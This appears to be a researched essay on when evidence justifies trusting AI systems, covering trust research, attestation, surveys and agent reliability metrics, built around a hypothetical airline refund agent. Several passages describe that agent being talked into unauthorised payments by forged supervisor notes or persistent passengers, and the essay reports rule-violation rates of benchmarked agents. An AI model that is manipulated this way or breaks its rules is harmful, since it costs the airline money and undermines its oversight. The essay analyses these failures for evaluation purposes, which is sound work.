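# Reliability, Safety and Attestation as Grounds for Trust in AI

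## What would justify trusting an AI system?

Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by their developers, and nobody can yet determine with much confidence what rules a finished system follows. Anyone who depends on such a system, whether to sort medical scans or to answer an airline's customers, must therefore rely on outside evidence such as test results, mathematical proofs and records of past use. Usually they have not seen this evidence themselves and have only someone else's account of it. An attestation is a checkable statement, by an identified party or device, that a named system has a stated property or passed a stated test. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have all asked when such evidence makes it reasonable to depend on a machine, but they use the same few words in different senses.

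To distinguish the senses, suppose an airline lets an AI agent handle refund requests. The agent reads a passenger's message, looks up the booking, applies the airline's written refund policy and, if a refund is allowed, sends the money to the card used to buy the ticket. A separate company, the operator, runs the agent for the airline and claims that the agent makes an unauthorised refund in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests.

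Nobody can check that claim without a specification, a statement of what the system must and must not do that is precise enough to check. Here, a request is one whole conversation, from the passenger's first message until the case closes. A refund is unauthorised if the policy in force that day did not permit that payment, in that amount, to that card, given what the booking record showed. The claim also assumes an operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. For the agent, this is whatever the airline's real passengers send, including the dishonest ones. At 2,000 requests a day, an agent that only just met the claim would make about one unauthorised refund every five days.

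### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and could harm them. Reliance is the act of depending on it, such as following its advice or letting it act unchecked. An airline manager who lets an AI agent pay refunds without a clerk's review relies on it. A manager who is willing to do this, but whose payment system does not yet accept the agent's instructions, trusts the agent without relying on it.

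*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, process controllers and similar machines, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. It describes the "willingness" definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), as the most widely used. Lee and See chose "attitude" instead to separate beliefs about a machine, the attitude that grows out of those beliefs, the intention to use the machine, and the use itself. Heavy workload, self-confidence or lack of time can break the link between attitude and use, so how much people use a system is a poor measure of how much they trust it. This consequence matters more than the choice of word, since both definitions distinguish trust from reliance and both require that the person has something to lose.

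A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify depending on it, whether or not anyone trusts it. Calibrated trust rises and falls with trustworthiness. People tend to misuse a machine when they trust it beyond its abilities, and to leave it unused when they trust it too little. Lee and See give cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Trust can also be too coarse. A manager might have good grounds to let the refund agent handle cancelled flights but none to let it handle medical exemptions, so a single overall level of trust would be wrong for both tasks.

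Calibration concerns whether trust matches trustworthiness, but not why. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) address the reason for the match in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that trust in an AI system is always trust in some contract, stated or implied, about how the system will behave. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a person's trust is warranted only if that capability causes the trust. An experimenter could test this by measuring trust, changing the system's real capability (by handicapping it, say, or replacing it with a perfect substitute), and measuring trust again. If the manager trusts the refund agent because its chat window looks polished, secretly making the agent worse would not change that trust. The trust is therefore unwarranted, and even if the agent is excellent, the manager is right to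 trust it only by luck.

Under the causal definition, attestation can give warranted trust to someone who never examines the system, but only if a worse system would have failed to get a certificate and the person would have trusted it less without one.

### Reliability, safety and robustness

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define dependability as the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted". Their second definition supplies a criterion, that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This definition is more useful because every real system fails sometimes, and applying it requires someone to state how often and how badly is too much. They define trust as "accepted dependence", and the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling, as when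 a passenger can get a refund only through the agent.

Dependability includes reliability, safety and robustness. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is specified to do under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm, including when the system fails. Robustness is the ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or because of an adversary. Avižienis and colleagues treat it as dependability with respect to faults from outside the system.

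Reliability, safety and robustness can each hold without the others. Suppose an airline's refund agent applies the refund policy correctly for years, but prints the full card number in every confirmation email and pays out whenever somebody pastes in a forged note from a supervisor. If the stated conditions are honest passengers with ordinary requests, and the specification doesn't mention card numbers, the agent is reliable but neither safe nor robust. Now suppose the agent misjudges one request in twenty and any persistent passenger can persuade it to pay, but the airline's bank refuses payments above €50 and stops after ten a day. The airline can lose at most €500 a day, so the arrangement may well be safe even though the agent is neither reliable nor robust. Finally, suppose no forged document or clever message ever gets an improper payment out of the agent, but a fault in its own payment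 code sends every fiftieth refund twice. That agent is robust against outsiders but unreliable, and if the sums are large enough, it is also unsafe.

Avižienis and colleagues also point out that some attributes conflict, such as availability and safety. An operator who switches the agent off at the first sign of fraud protects the airline's money but leaves honest passengers waiting.

The operator's figure of 1 in 10,000 is a claim about reliability for only one kind of error. It does not bound the size of a single wrong payment, as a safety claim would have to. Its relevance to robustness depends on how many attackers the operational profile includes.

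### Whether people can trust machines or only rely on them

Some philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. They use a distinction that goes back to Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). We rely on both people and things, but to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill. A person who lets us down may betray us, whereas a broken lift only disappoints us. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" on the grounds that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

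*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that we can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. To trust someone to do a thing is to be confident that they will do it, to believe them competent, and to be vulnerable if they fail. An AI system can meet these conditions. But trust also involves the possibility of betrayal and a belief that the other party acts out of goodwill towards us or because of a commitment they ought to honour. AI systems feel nothing towards their users and cannot bear moral responsibility, so they cannot act from either motive. AI would qualify if trust were only a rational prediction of behaviour, but Ryan replies that this is just reliance. He borrows Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff properly because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but they would hardly say that they trust him. Ryan also worries that calling a machine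 trustworthy takes responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it.

Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, replies that people do trust inanimate objects, whatever the standard theories permit. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust that needs no goodwill in its object, such as that of a climber who has stopped asking whether a rope will hold. Jacovi and colleagues agree that AI has no real intent, but observe that people attribute intent to it anyway, so "reliance" describes their state of mind badly. Even a view that ties trust to agency can allow for trust in artificial agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones (1996) as holding that machinery can only be relied on, while agents can be trusted, whether "natural or artificial". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues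 (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, propose treating trust in AI and trust between people as two concepts with a common core. They concede that accounts based purely on prediction have trouble telling trust from reliance, and they want "trustworthy AI" to capture the ethical choices that go into a system's design and use.

Ryan seems right about responsibility, but his argument does not address the question of evidence, because anyone who accepts it can replace "trust" with "reliance" and will still need to know when reliance is justified. Nguyen's account fits attestation rather well, because an attestation is meant to let people stop checking, and a manager who checks every refund does not need one. A narrower dispute is closer to the practical problem. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, reports that Baron thinks a sound inductive basis is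 enough for appropriate trust in a system that nobody can explain, while Fan thinks the opacity rules such trust out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. If Fan were right, no number of successful tests could justify trust in the refund agent.

### Declarations, opinions and signed reports

Much of the work on checkable claims about AI goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. OpenAI wrote in its summary that many organisations had by then published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had difficulty verifying whether the systems followed them. A user might want to verify a translation service's promise of privacy, or a regulator might want to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. The report recommended ten mechanisms. The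 institutional ones included third-party audits, bounties for finding flaws, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Others involved software, such as audit trails, or hardware, such as secure processors for machine learning.

The list put auditing and secure hardware under separate headings. The word "attestation" now refers to the output of both, as well as to companies' statements about themselves.

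A supplier's declaration is the operator's statement that the agent meets the 1 in 10,000 figure, perhaps made in a standard document about the system, such as a model card or factsheet. It comes from the party that knows the system best and gains most from a good result. The declaration does not justify trust if the operator would have issued it regardless of the test results, so its value depends largely on how much a false statement would harm the operator.

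In an audit, a party other than the team that built an AI system examines the system or its developer against stated criteria. The auditor then gives an opinion, which is a judgement limited by what they could see and when they looked. Certification goes a step further, with an authorised body formally declaring that a system or organisation meets a standard.

In remote attestation, secure hardware signs a report of which code is running on it, typically inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the machine's own operator. The report identifies the software but contains no judgement of its quality. An agent that pays one improper refund in fifty would get as valid a signature as one that pays one in a million.

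An audit, a hardware report and a declaration from the operator can work together. The auditor tests a particular version of the agent, the hardware report shows that this version is running today, and the declaration commits the operator to telling the airline before changing anything.

### When a user is right to rely on an attestation

Suppose the airline manager receives an attestation that the agent meets its claim, and must decide whether to dismiss the clerks who check its payments. Jacovi and colleagues note that trust based on a system's observed behaviour requires both a trustworthy system and a trustworthy evaluation of it. For someone who sees only the attestation, the requirement grows to five conditions, all of which must hold.

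1. The specification says what matters to the person relying on it. Avižienis and colleagues count two ways for a service to fail: it departs from its specification, or the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The refund claim covers money that the airline should not have paid. A passenger worries about the opposite error, a refund that the airline owes and the agent refuses, and an agent that refused everybody would meet the claim perfectly.

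2. The evidence supports the claim. It may consist of test results, of formal verification (a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification for every input in a defined set) or of a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). For tests, Jacovi and colleagues list what has to be true: the data have correct labels and represent real use, real use does not drift far from them, and the measure matches the contract. Quantity matters too. An agent ten times worse than the operator claims would still get through 500 representative test requests without an error about six times in ten.

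3. The running system is the one that the attesting party examined. The operator may since have switched to a newer model, reworded the agent's instructions or connected it to another database. Any of these can alter its behaviour, and the chat window would look the same to the manager.

4. The attesting party is credible. It needs the competence to judge, enough access to judge from, and some reason to report a bad result. Jacovi and colleagues class the question of which experts deserve trust as one of trust between people, and Ryan's objection has no force at this point, since auditors and companies can betray those who depend on them. For a hardware report, the manager depends in a similar way on the manufacturer.

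5. The user understands what the attestation covers. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, point out that a mathematical proof about an AI system is as opaque to most people as the system itself. They separate a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness that a user perceives, which the user builds up from whatever cues he or she notices and knows how to interpret. A passenger who sees the word "certified" beside the chat window may take it as a promise of fair treatment, when the certificate concerns only the airline's losses.

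Strength on one condition does not make up for failure on another. A flawless proof about last month's version of the agent gives the manager little reason to rely on this month's, and an honest auditor working from the wrong specification will attest to the wrong thing. If all five conditions hold, the manager knows roughly how often the agent will make a payment it should not. The airline has to decide for itself whether one such payment every five days is acceptable, given how large the payments can be and what the clerks cost.

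## What leads people to trust and use AI systems?

Few users know whether an AI system meets the conditions that would justify relying on it. They judge it by things like whether it helps them, what mistakes they have seen it make, and what they think of the company that runs it. Surveys give rough estimates of how many people trust and use AI, and experiments show how trust changes when people learn a system's accuracy or see it fail.

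### Use has grown while trust has fallen

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The samples matched each country's adults fairly well by age, gender and region, although people over 65 were slightly under-represented in eight countries. Researchers at the University of Melbourne carried out the work independently, with some funding from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm.

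The survey measured trust by asking people how willing they were to rely on an AI system's output and share information with it. Some 46% were at least somewhat willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. While 66% said they used AI regularly, "regularly" included anyone who used it every few months. Only 38% used it weekly or daily, fewer than were willing to trust it. The trust and use questions also covered different systems, since some respondents answered the trust questions about hiring software or medical AI. Among those who answered about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, 44% were willing to trust it. If this group used AI as much as respondents overall, at least one in five of them used it every few months or more often without being willing to trust it.

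The change over time is better evidence of a gap between trust and use. Gillespie and colleagues compared their results in 17 countries with a survey from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees using it at work rose from 54% to 67%. Each survey questioned different people, so the results don't show whether the same individuals lost trust and kept using AI. Across countries, however, higher trust goes with higher use. In emerging economies, 57% of people trust AI and 80% use it at least every few months, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies.

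Surveys from 2026 suggest that AI use in the United States has kept rising even though many Americans are wary of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though part of the rise may come from a change in the question. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults but were the most likely to expect a negative effect, at 48%. In June, Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 37% in 2021. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), which draws on surveys by the polling company Morning Consult, found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then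 softened, while use kept rising.

Most of these questions concern AI's effect on society or the companies that make it. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may still believe a chatbot's answer about baggage rules, so a bad opinion of AI in general is weak evidence that users doubt its answers.

### Whether trust has to come before use

In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), Gillespie calls the public's trust "central to sustained acceptance and adoption". Her survey measured acceptance as an opinion, by asking how far people accept or approve of the use of AI, and adoption by how often they use it. Trust correlated more strongly with acceptance (0.70) than with use (0.48). The square of 0.48 is 0.23, so differences in trust account for less than a quarter of the differences in use.

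A poll by Edelman, a communications firm, showed the same split. People in Germany, the UK and the US who trusted AI tended to embrace it, and those who distrusted it tended to reject it (Fortune, 2025). But use hardly varies with concern about AI. According to Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It*, the polling company YouGov found in October 2026 that 55% of US adults with at least one concern about AI used it every week, compared with 61% of those with no concerns.

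The technology acceptance model, an older theory from research on office software, explains use without including trust as a cause. Fred Davis set it out in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989). He used short questionnaires to measure perceived usefulness, which is how much a person thinks a system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use, which is how free of effort they think using it would be. In his first study, the correlation with people's reported use was 0.63 for usefulness and 0.45 for ease of use. Later researchers added trust to the model as another cause. Because the model measures beliefs, a system that people wrongly think is useful will score well. In this tradition, "acceptance" means using a system or intending to, the opposite of how Gillespie and colleagues use the word.

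Recent survey figures fit rather well with the idea that people use AI because it is useful and easy to use. Gillespie and colleagues found that 65% of people think AI systems can give accurate output and a helpful service, while only 52% think they are safe and ethically sound. Someone who thinks AI is helpful but not safe or ethical would have good reason to use it and still disapprove of it. Anyone who can type a sentence can use a chatbot, and most of the workers surveyed used free public ones.

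People therefore do not need to trust AI systems to use them, at least over the few years for which there are figures. Trust may still affect how they use them. A manager needs little trust to let an AI agent draft replies to passengers if she reads each one before it goes out, but far more to let it send refunds without checking them. Surveys that count how often people use AI do not distinguish between these two kinds of use, so they probably understate how much trust matters where people let a system act unchecked.

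The correlations also don't show whether favorable views of AI lead people to use it or result from using it. YouGov found that 52% of weekly users thought AI's effect on society was positive, compared with 6% of people who never use it, but its analyst said the data could not distinguish between the two explanations.

### What people say would reassure them

Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether certain safeguards would make people more willing to trust an AI system. The table shows the share who agreed at least somewhat.

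| "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…" | Agree |
| --- | --- |
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train employees to use it responsibly and safely | 84% |
| Humans can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| It adheres to international AI standards | 83% |
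| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party assures it | 74% |

On average, 83% agreed. In the 17 countries with earlier data, average agreement rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024, while trust fell.

The first seven items lie within four points of each other, so their order means little, especially as respondents could agree with every item without choosing between safeguards or paying for one. The lower figure for independent assurance is more interesting, because most AI certification schemes offer outside assurance. People may doubt the assurers, or the phrase "assured by an independent third party" may mean little to those who have never met it. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but it does suggest that an airline would gain more goodwill by telling passengers that a person can overrule its AI refund agent than by telling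 them that an auditor has approved it.

Gillespie and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to find which beliefs best predict trust. Confidence in institutions, together with the belief that current laws make AI safe, had by far the largest weight, at 0.62. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11 and worry about risks −0.08. The researchers call these "drivers" of trust, but elsewhere they warn that such models do not establish causes. All the answers came from one questionnaire, and people who feel warmly about AI in general will tend to rate the technology, the companies and the laws highly, so experiments are needed to find out what changes trust.

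### Performance and other influences

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled the results of studies on trust in robots. Across all the factors studied, the average correlation with trust was 0.26, and the average effect in experiments was 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large by the standards of psychology. The robot's performance had the strongest association with trust, its surroundings had a moderate one, and the person's characteristics had almost none. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) pooled 65 articles on trust in AI. Reliability again predicted trust, but so did human-likeness, which is not evidence of how well a system works. Unlike in the 2011 analysis, people's own characteristics mattered as well.

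*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested people's trust in classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) with accuracies of 3%, 76% or 97%. Some classifiers came with explanations that reflected how they actually worked, and others with explanations that did not. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the classifier's answer and away from the truth. No classifier earned more trust than a more accurate one. At 97% accuracy, people reported the same average trust whether or not the explanations were faithful, which suggests that users may not notice a misleading explanation.

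*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), by contrast, found that people who corrected a system's mistakes trusted it less than people who did not. About 150 people watched a system detect objects in images over several rounds, as its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same, and some of them also corrected its mistakes. Whether people made corrections explained about 5% of the variation in trust. One possible reason for the lower trust is that correcting mistakes makes a person dwell on them. The change in accuracy had no detectable effect on trust, but the study was small enough to have missed a modest one. People who saw an improvement were more likely to believe that the system was learning from them.

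Unreliability was the most common concern among the Claude users interviewed for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Anthropic used its chatbot, Claude, to interview 80,508 users in December 2025 and sort their answers. Unreliability came up in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Users raised 2.3 concerns on average. On decision-making, 37% said that unreliability got in the way of good decisions, most of them from direct experience, while 22% praised AI as an aid.

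Yet these people kept using AI. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliable output themselves, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefit to their decisions. Concern about jobs predicted a user's overall view of AI better than any other concern did. Anthropic interviewed only active users of its own product, so it heard little from people who had stopped using it because of errors. The interviews support the view that people notice poor performance and care about it, but they do not measure how much an error reduces trust.

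### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments to test how a model's stated and observed accuracy affect trust. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers varied both the accuracy figure they gave participants and the accuracy participants observed. They measured how often people switched to the model's answer and how much trust they reported. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on the accuracy people then observed.

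People may trust an AI system more simply because it comes with an accuracy figure. In the experiments for *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants used a machine's predictions to help them judge whether pieces of writing were genuine or deceptive. Telling them that the machine was 87% accurate raised their trust in it. Lower figures raised it less, but even a claimed accuracy of 50%, no better than tossing a coin, produced more trust than giving no figure. This effect almost disappeared when the researchers explained the 50% as a number of correct predictions out of a total. Participants had apparently taken the percentage as a sign of quality without working out what it meant.

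That result has not proved dependable. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive? (2020)* describes a later experiment on the same kind of task, in which a statement of accuracy combined with written guidelines did not significantly raise trust. Participants did trust the machine's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Separate experiments test what a certificate or a proof adds to a bare accuracy figure.

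Users have little besides the stated figure to help them judge how often rare failures happen. Suppose the airline manager reads 50 of the refund agent's cases every week for a year, and the agent only just meets its claim of 1 unauthorised refund in 10,000 requests. The manager has about a 23% chance of seeing even one unauthorised refund. Seeing none, the likely result, will feel like strong evidence that the claim is true, but the manager still couldn't tell whether the agent errs at the claimed rate, half that rate or twice that rate.

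### When people see a system fail

A manager who does see an error may overreact to it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on the basis of their applications. Participants first watched a statistical model make predictions, a human make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their payment would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it beat the human. People forgave the model's mistakes less readily than a human's, even though choosing the worse forecaster cost them money.

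*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reviews research on algorithm aversion and suggests that people have little tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes because they want perfect predictions. The review adds that people are warier when a task seems subjective, when the stakes are high and when they cannot see how the algorithm reached its answer. Some researchers have reduced the aversion by giving people a choice of training algorithm, or by presenting the system as one that considers individual characteristics. The second remedy should worry anyone who cares about calibration, because changing a system's description can raise trust without changing the system.

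Nearly all of these experiments used programs that return a single prediction, which people could soon compare with the right answer. A language model writes fluent paragraphs on any subject, and its user often has no right answer to check them against. Its mistakes may therefore do less damage to trust because fewer people notice them. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees' trust in AI at work fell meaningfully in 10 of 17 countries between 2022 and 2024. They suggest, plausibly, that workers had encountered invented facts and adjusted their expectations, but their survey did not test this explanation.

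### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The participants who abandoned the better forecasting model under-relied on it. Over-reliance is harder to establish from surveys. Gillespie and colleagues report that 66% of employees had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, some of them only rarely, and that 42% had done so at least sometimes. Not all of this was over-reliance, since much of the unchecked output may have been correct and checking everything would waste time. Stronger evidence of over-reliance is that 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

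Researchers need to know the right answer in each case to measure either error properly. It also helps to record what the person would have decided alone, because someone who agrees with a system may not have relied on it. Yin and colleagues therefore counted the cases in which people switched to the model's answer.

Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 recommendations from the airline's refund agent, each to pay or to refuse. The agent is right in 900 cases and wrong in 100. The clerk accepts 840 of the right recommendations and overrules 60, then accepts 60 of the wrong ones and corrects 40. Her under-reliance rate is 60 in 900, or about 7%, and her over-reliance rate is 60 in 100, or 60%. Only 880 of the final decisions are right, compared with 900 if she had accepted every recommendation. Yet she looks perfectly calibrated, because she followed a system that is 90% accurate exactly 90% of the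 time.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* gives a baseline for judging such results. The baseline is the higher of two scores, one from following the human in every case and the other from following the AI in every case. If the clerk working alone would get 850 cases right, the baseline is the agent's 900, and her review of the agent's work falls 20 short of it. To beat the baseline, she has to tell the agent's good recommendations from its bad ones, which she won't learn to do just by trusting it more or less.

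Whether more trust would help depends on how accurate the agent is. If it were right in only 800 cases, a clerk persuaded to approve all its decisions would do worse than one who ignored it and got her usual 850 right. It also depends on the cost of each kind of error. If a wrong payment loses the airline ten times as much as a wrong refusal, the airline may want the clerk to overrule the agent's payments more readily than its refusals, even if she then overrules some correct payments.

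If the agent is as good as the operator claims, it would make almost no errors in ordinary work, so the airline would have little data for measuring over-reliance. A clerk could go months without seeing an error and stop checking, and her figures would still be excellent until the agent got worse. The airline could test whether she is still checking by slipping known bad recommendations into her queue, with the payments blocked, and counting how many she stops.

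## How is reliability measured, and how reliable are current AI agents?

Developers usually report an AI agent's performance as its average success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with known answers. An average of 90% leaves out most of what an airline would want to know before letting an agent pay refunds. It doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same requests every time or on different ones each day, whether odd wording makes it fail, or whether its failures are clumsy emails or payments to the wrong card. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe average accuracy as a measure of capability and argue that a claim about reliability also needs a definition of failure, stated conditions of use, and evidence that fits both.

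### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times, with an independent 90% chance of success each time. The chance that all five attempts succeed, which researchers call pass^5, is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least one succeeds, which they call pass@5, is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. For k independent attempts with success rate p, pass^k is pᵏ and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

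Pass@k suits a programmer who can run an agent several times and keep the version that works. An airline's refund agent gets one attempt per passenger, and passengers with the same entitlement should get the same answer, so pass^k is closer to what the airline needs.

Another agent might always solve the same nine tasks in ten and always fail the tenth. Its average is also 90%, but so are its pass^5 and pass@5. The airline could find out which requests this agent fails on and send them to a clerk, which it could not do if the failures were random.

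### Twelve measures under four headings

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures of what the average leaves out. They group these under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four concerns that recur in the standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous machinery. They call the whole group "reliability", much as Avižienis and colleagues use "dependability". Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

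**Consistency.** To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each of T tasks several times and record p̂, the share of runs that succeed. The score is the average over all tasks of a simple function of p̂:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

A task that the agent solves in four runs out of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three out of five gives 0.04, and five out of five gives 1. None out of five also gives 1, because the measure concerns only whether the runs agree. With so few runs, it somewhat overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs.

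Princeton University's *Methodology* page gives the different formula used in an earlier preprint. It divided an estimate of the variance by p̂(1 − p̂), but for pass-or-fail results that estimate is always too large by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. Any task with mixed results came out below zero and was rounded up to zero by the researchers' code, so four successes in five scored the same as three in five. Several readers noticed the mistake, and the version published at the ICML conference in 2026 corrects it. Consistency figures from the preprint are therefore too low.

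The other consistency measures compare runs by the types of action an agent takes, the order in which it takes them, and the time and money it uses.

**Robustness.** Each of the three robustness measures is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The altered conditions are faults in the agent's tools, changes in the format of its data, and rewordings of its instructions.

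**Predictability.** After each task the researchers ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. Calibration here means the match between this stated confidence and the agent's real success rate, and has nothing to do with a user's trust. The researchers sort the N answers into B bins by confidence and compare the average confidence c̄ in each bin with the share of successes ȳ:

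P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose the refund agent handles 100 requests. It reports 90% confidence on 80 of them and gets 72 right, a perfect match. On the other 20 it reports 60% confidence but gets only 6 right, a gap of 0.3. That bin holds a fifth of the requests, so the score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94.

An agent that always reported 90% confidence and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help decide which refunds a clerk should check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a random success had higher confidence than a random failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting success as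 1 and failure as 0.

**Safety.** Compliance, S_comp, is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of its rules. Harm severity, S_harm, is 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation in each of the remaining tasks, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The safety score combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how badly:

R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

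If the refund agent broke a rule in 10% of conversations, with an average severity of 0.5, it would score 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out and treat it as a hard constraint, because severe violations are rare and an average would hide them. An agent that caused a disaster in one task in a hundred, and otherwise broke no rules, would score 0.99 for safety. If safety were a fourth part of the average, this agent's overall score would be only 0.0025 lower than that of an otherwise identical agent that never caused a disaster. The safety score can also obscure severe violations, though to a lesser extent. An agent that committed only low-severity violations, in 4% of its tasks, would get the same 0.99, so an airline would want to see the number of violations at each level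 of severity.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. In the airline tasks, a simulated customer asks for a refund, a cancellation or a booking change, and the agent has to follow a written policy. The agent passes if the booking database ends up in the right state.

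The protocol called for five runs of every task. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's output, so any remaining variation came from sources such as the way busy servers carry out arithmetic. To test robustness, they used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also injected tool faults and renamed or reformatted data fields, for example by changing "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". GPT-4o also judged whether agents had broken any rules.

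Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. The table shows the airline-task scores for three models: Claude 3 Haiku (a small model from March 2024), GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

| Measure | What it compares or counts | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Accuracy* | Share of runs that succeed | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
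| Outcome consistency | Success or failure across runs | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Action types | Mix of actions across runs | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Action order | Sequence of actions across runs | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Resource use | Cost and time across runs | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy with tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Format robustness | Accuracy with altered data formats | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
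| Prompt robustness | Accuracy with reworded requests | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | Confidence against success rate | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | Confidence in successes against failures | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | Confidence against each outcome | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks with no violation | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Harm severity | Mildness of violations | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

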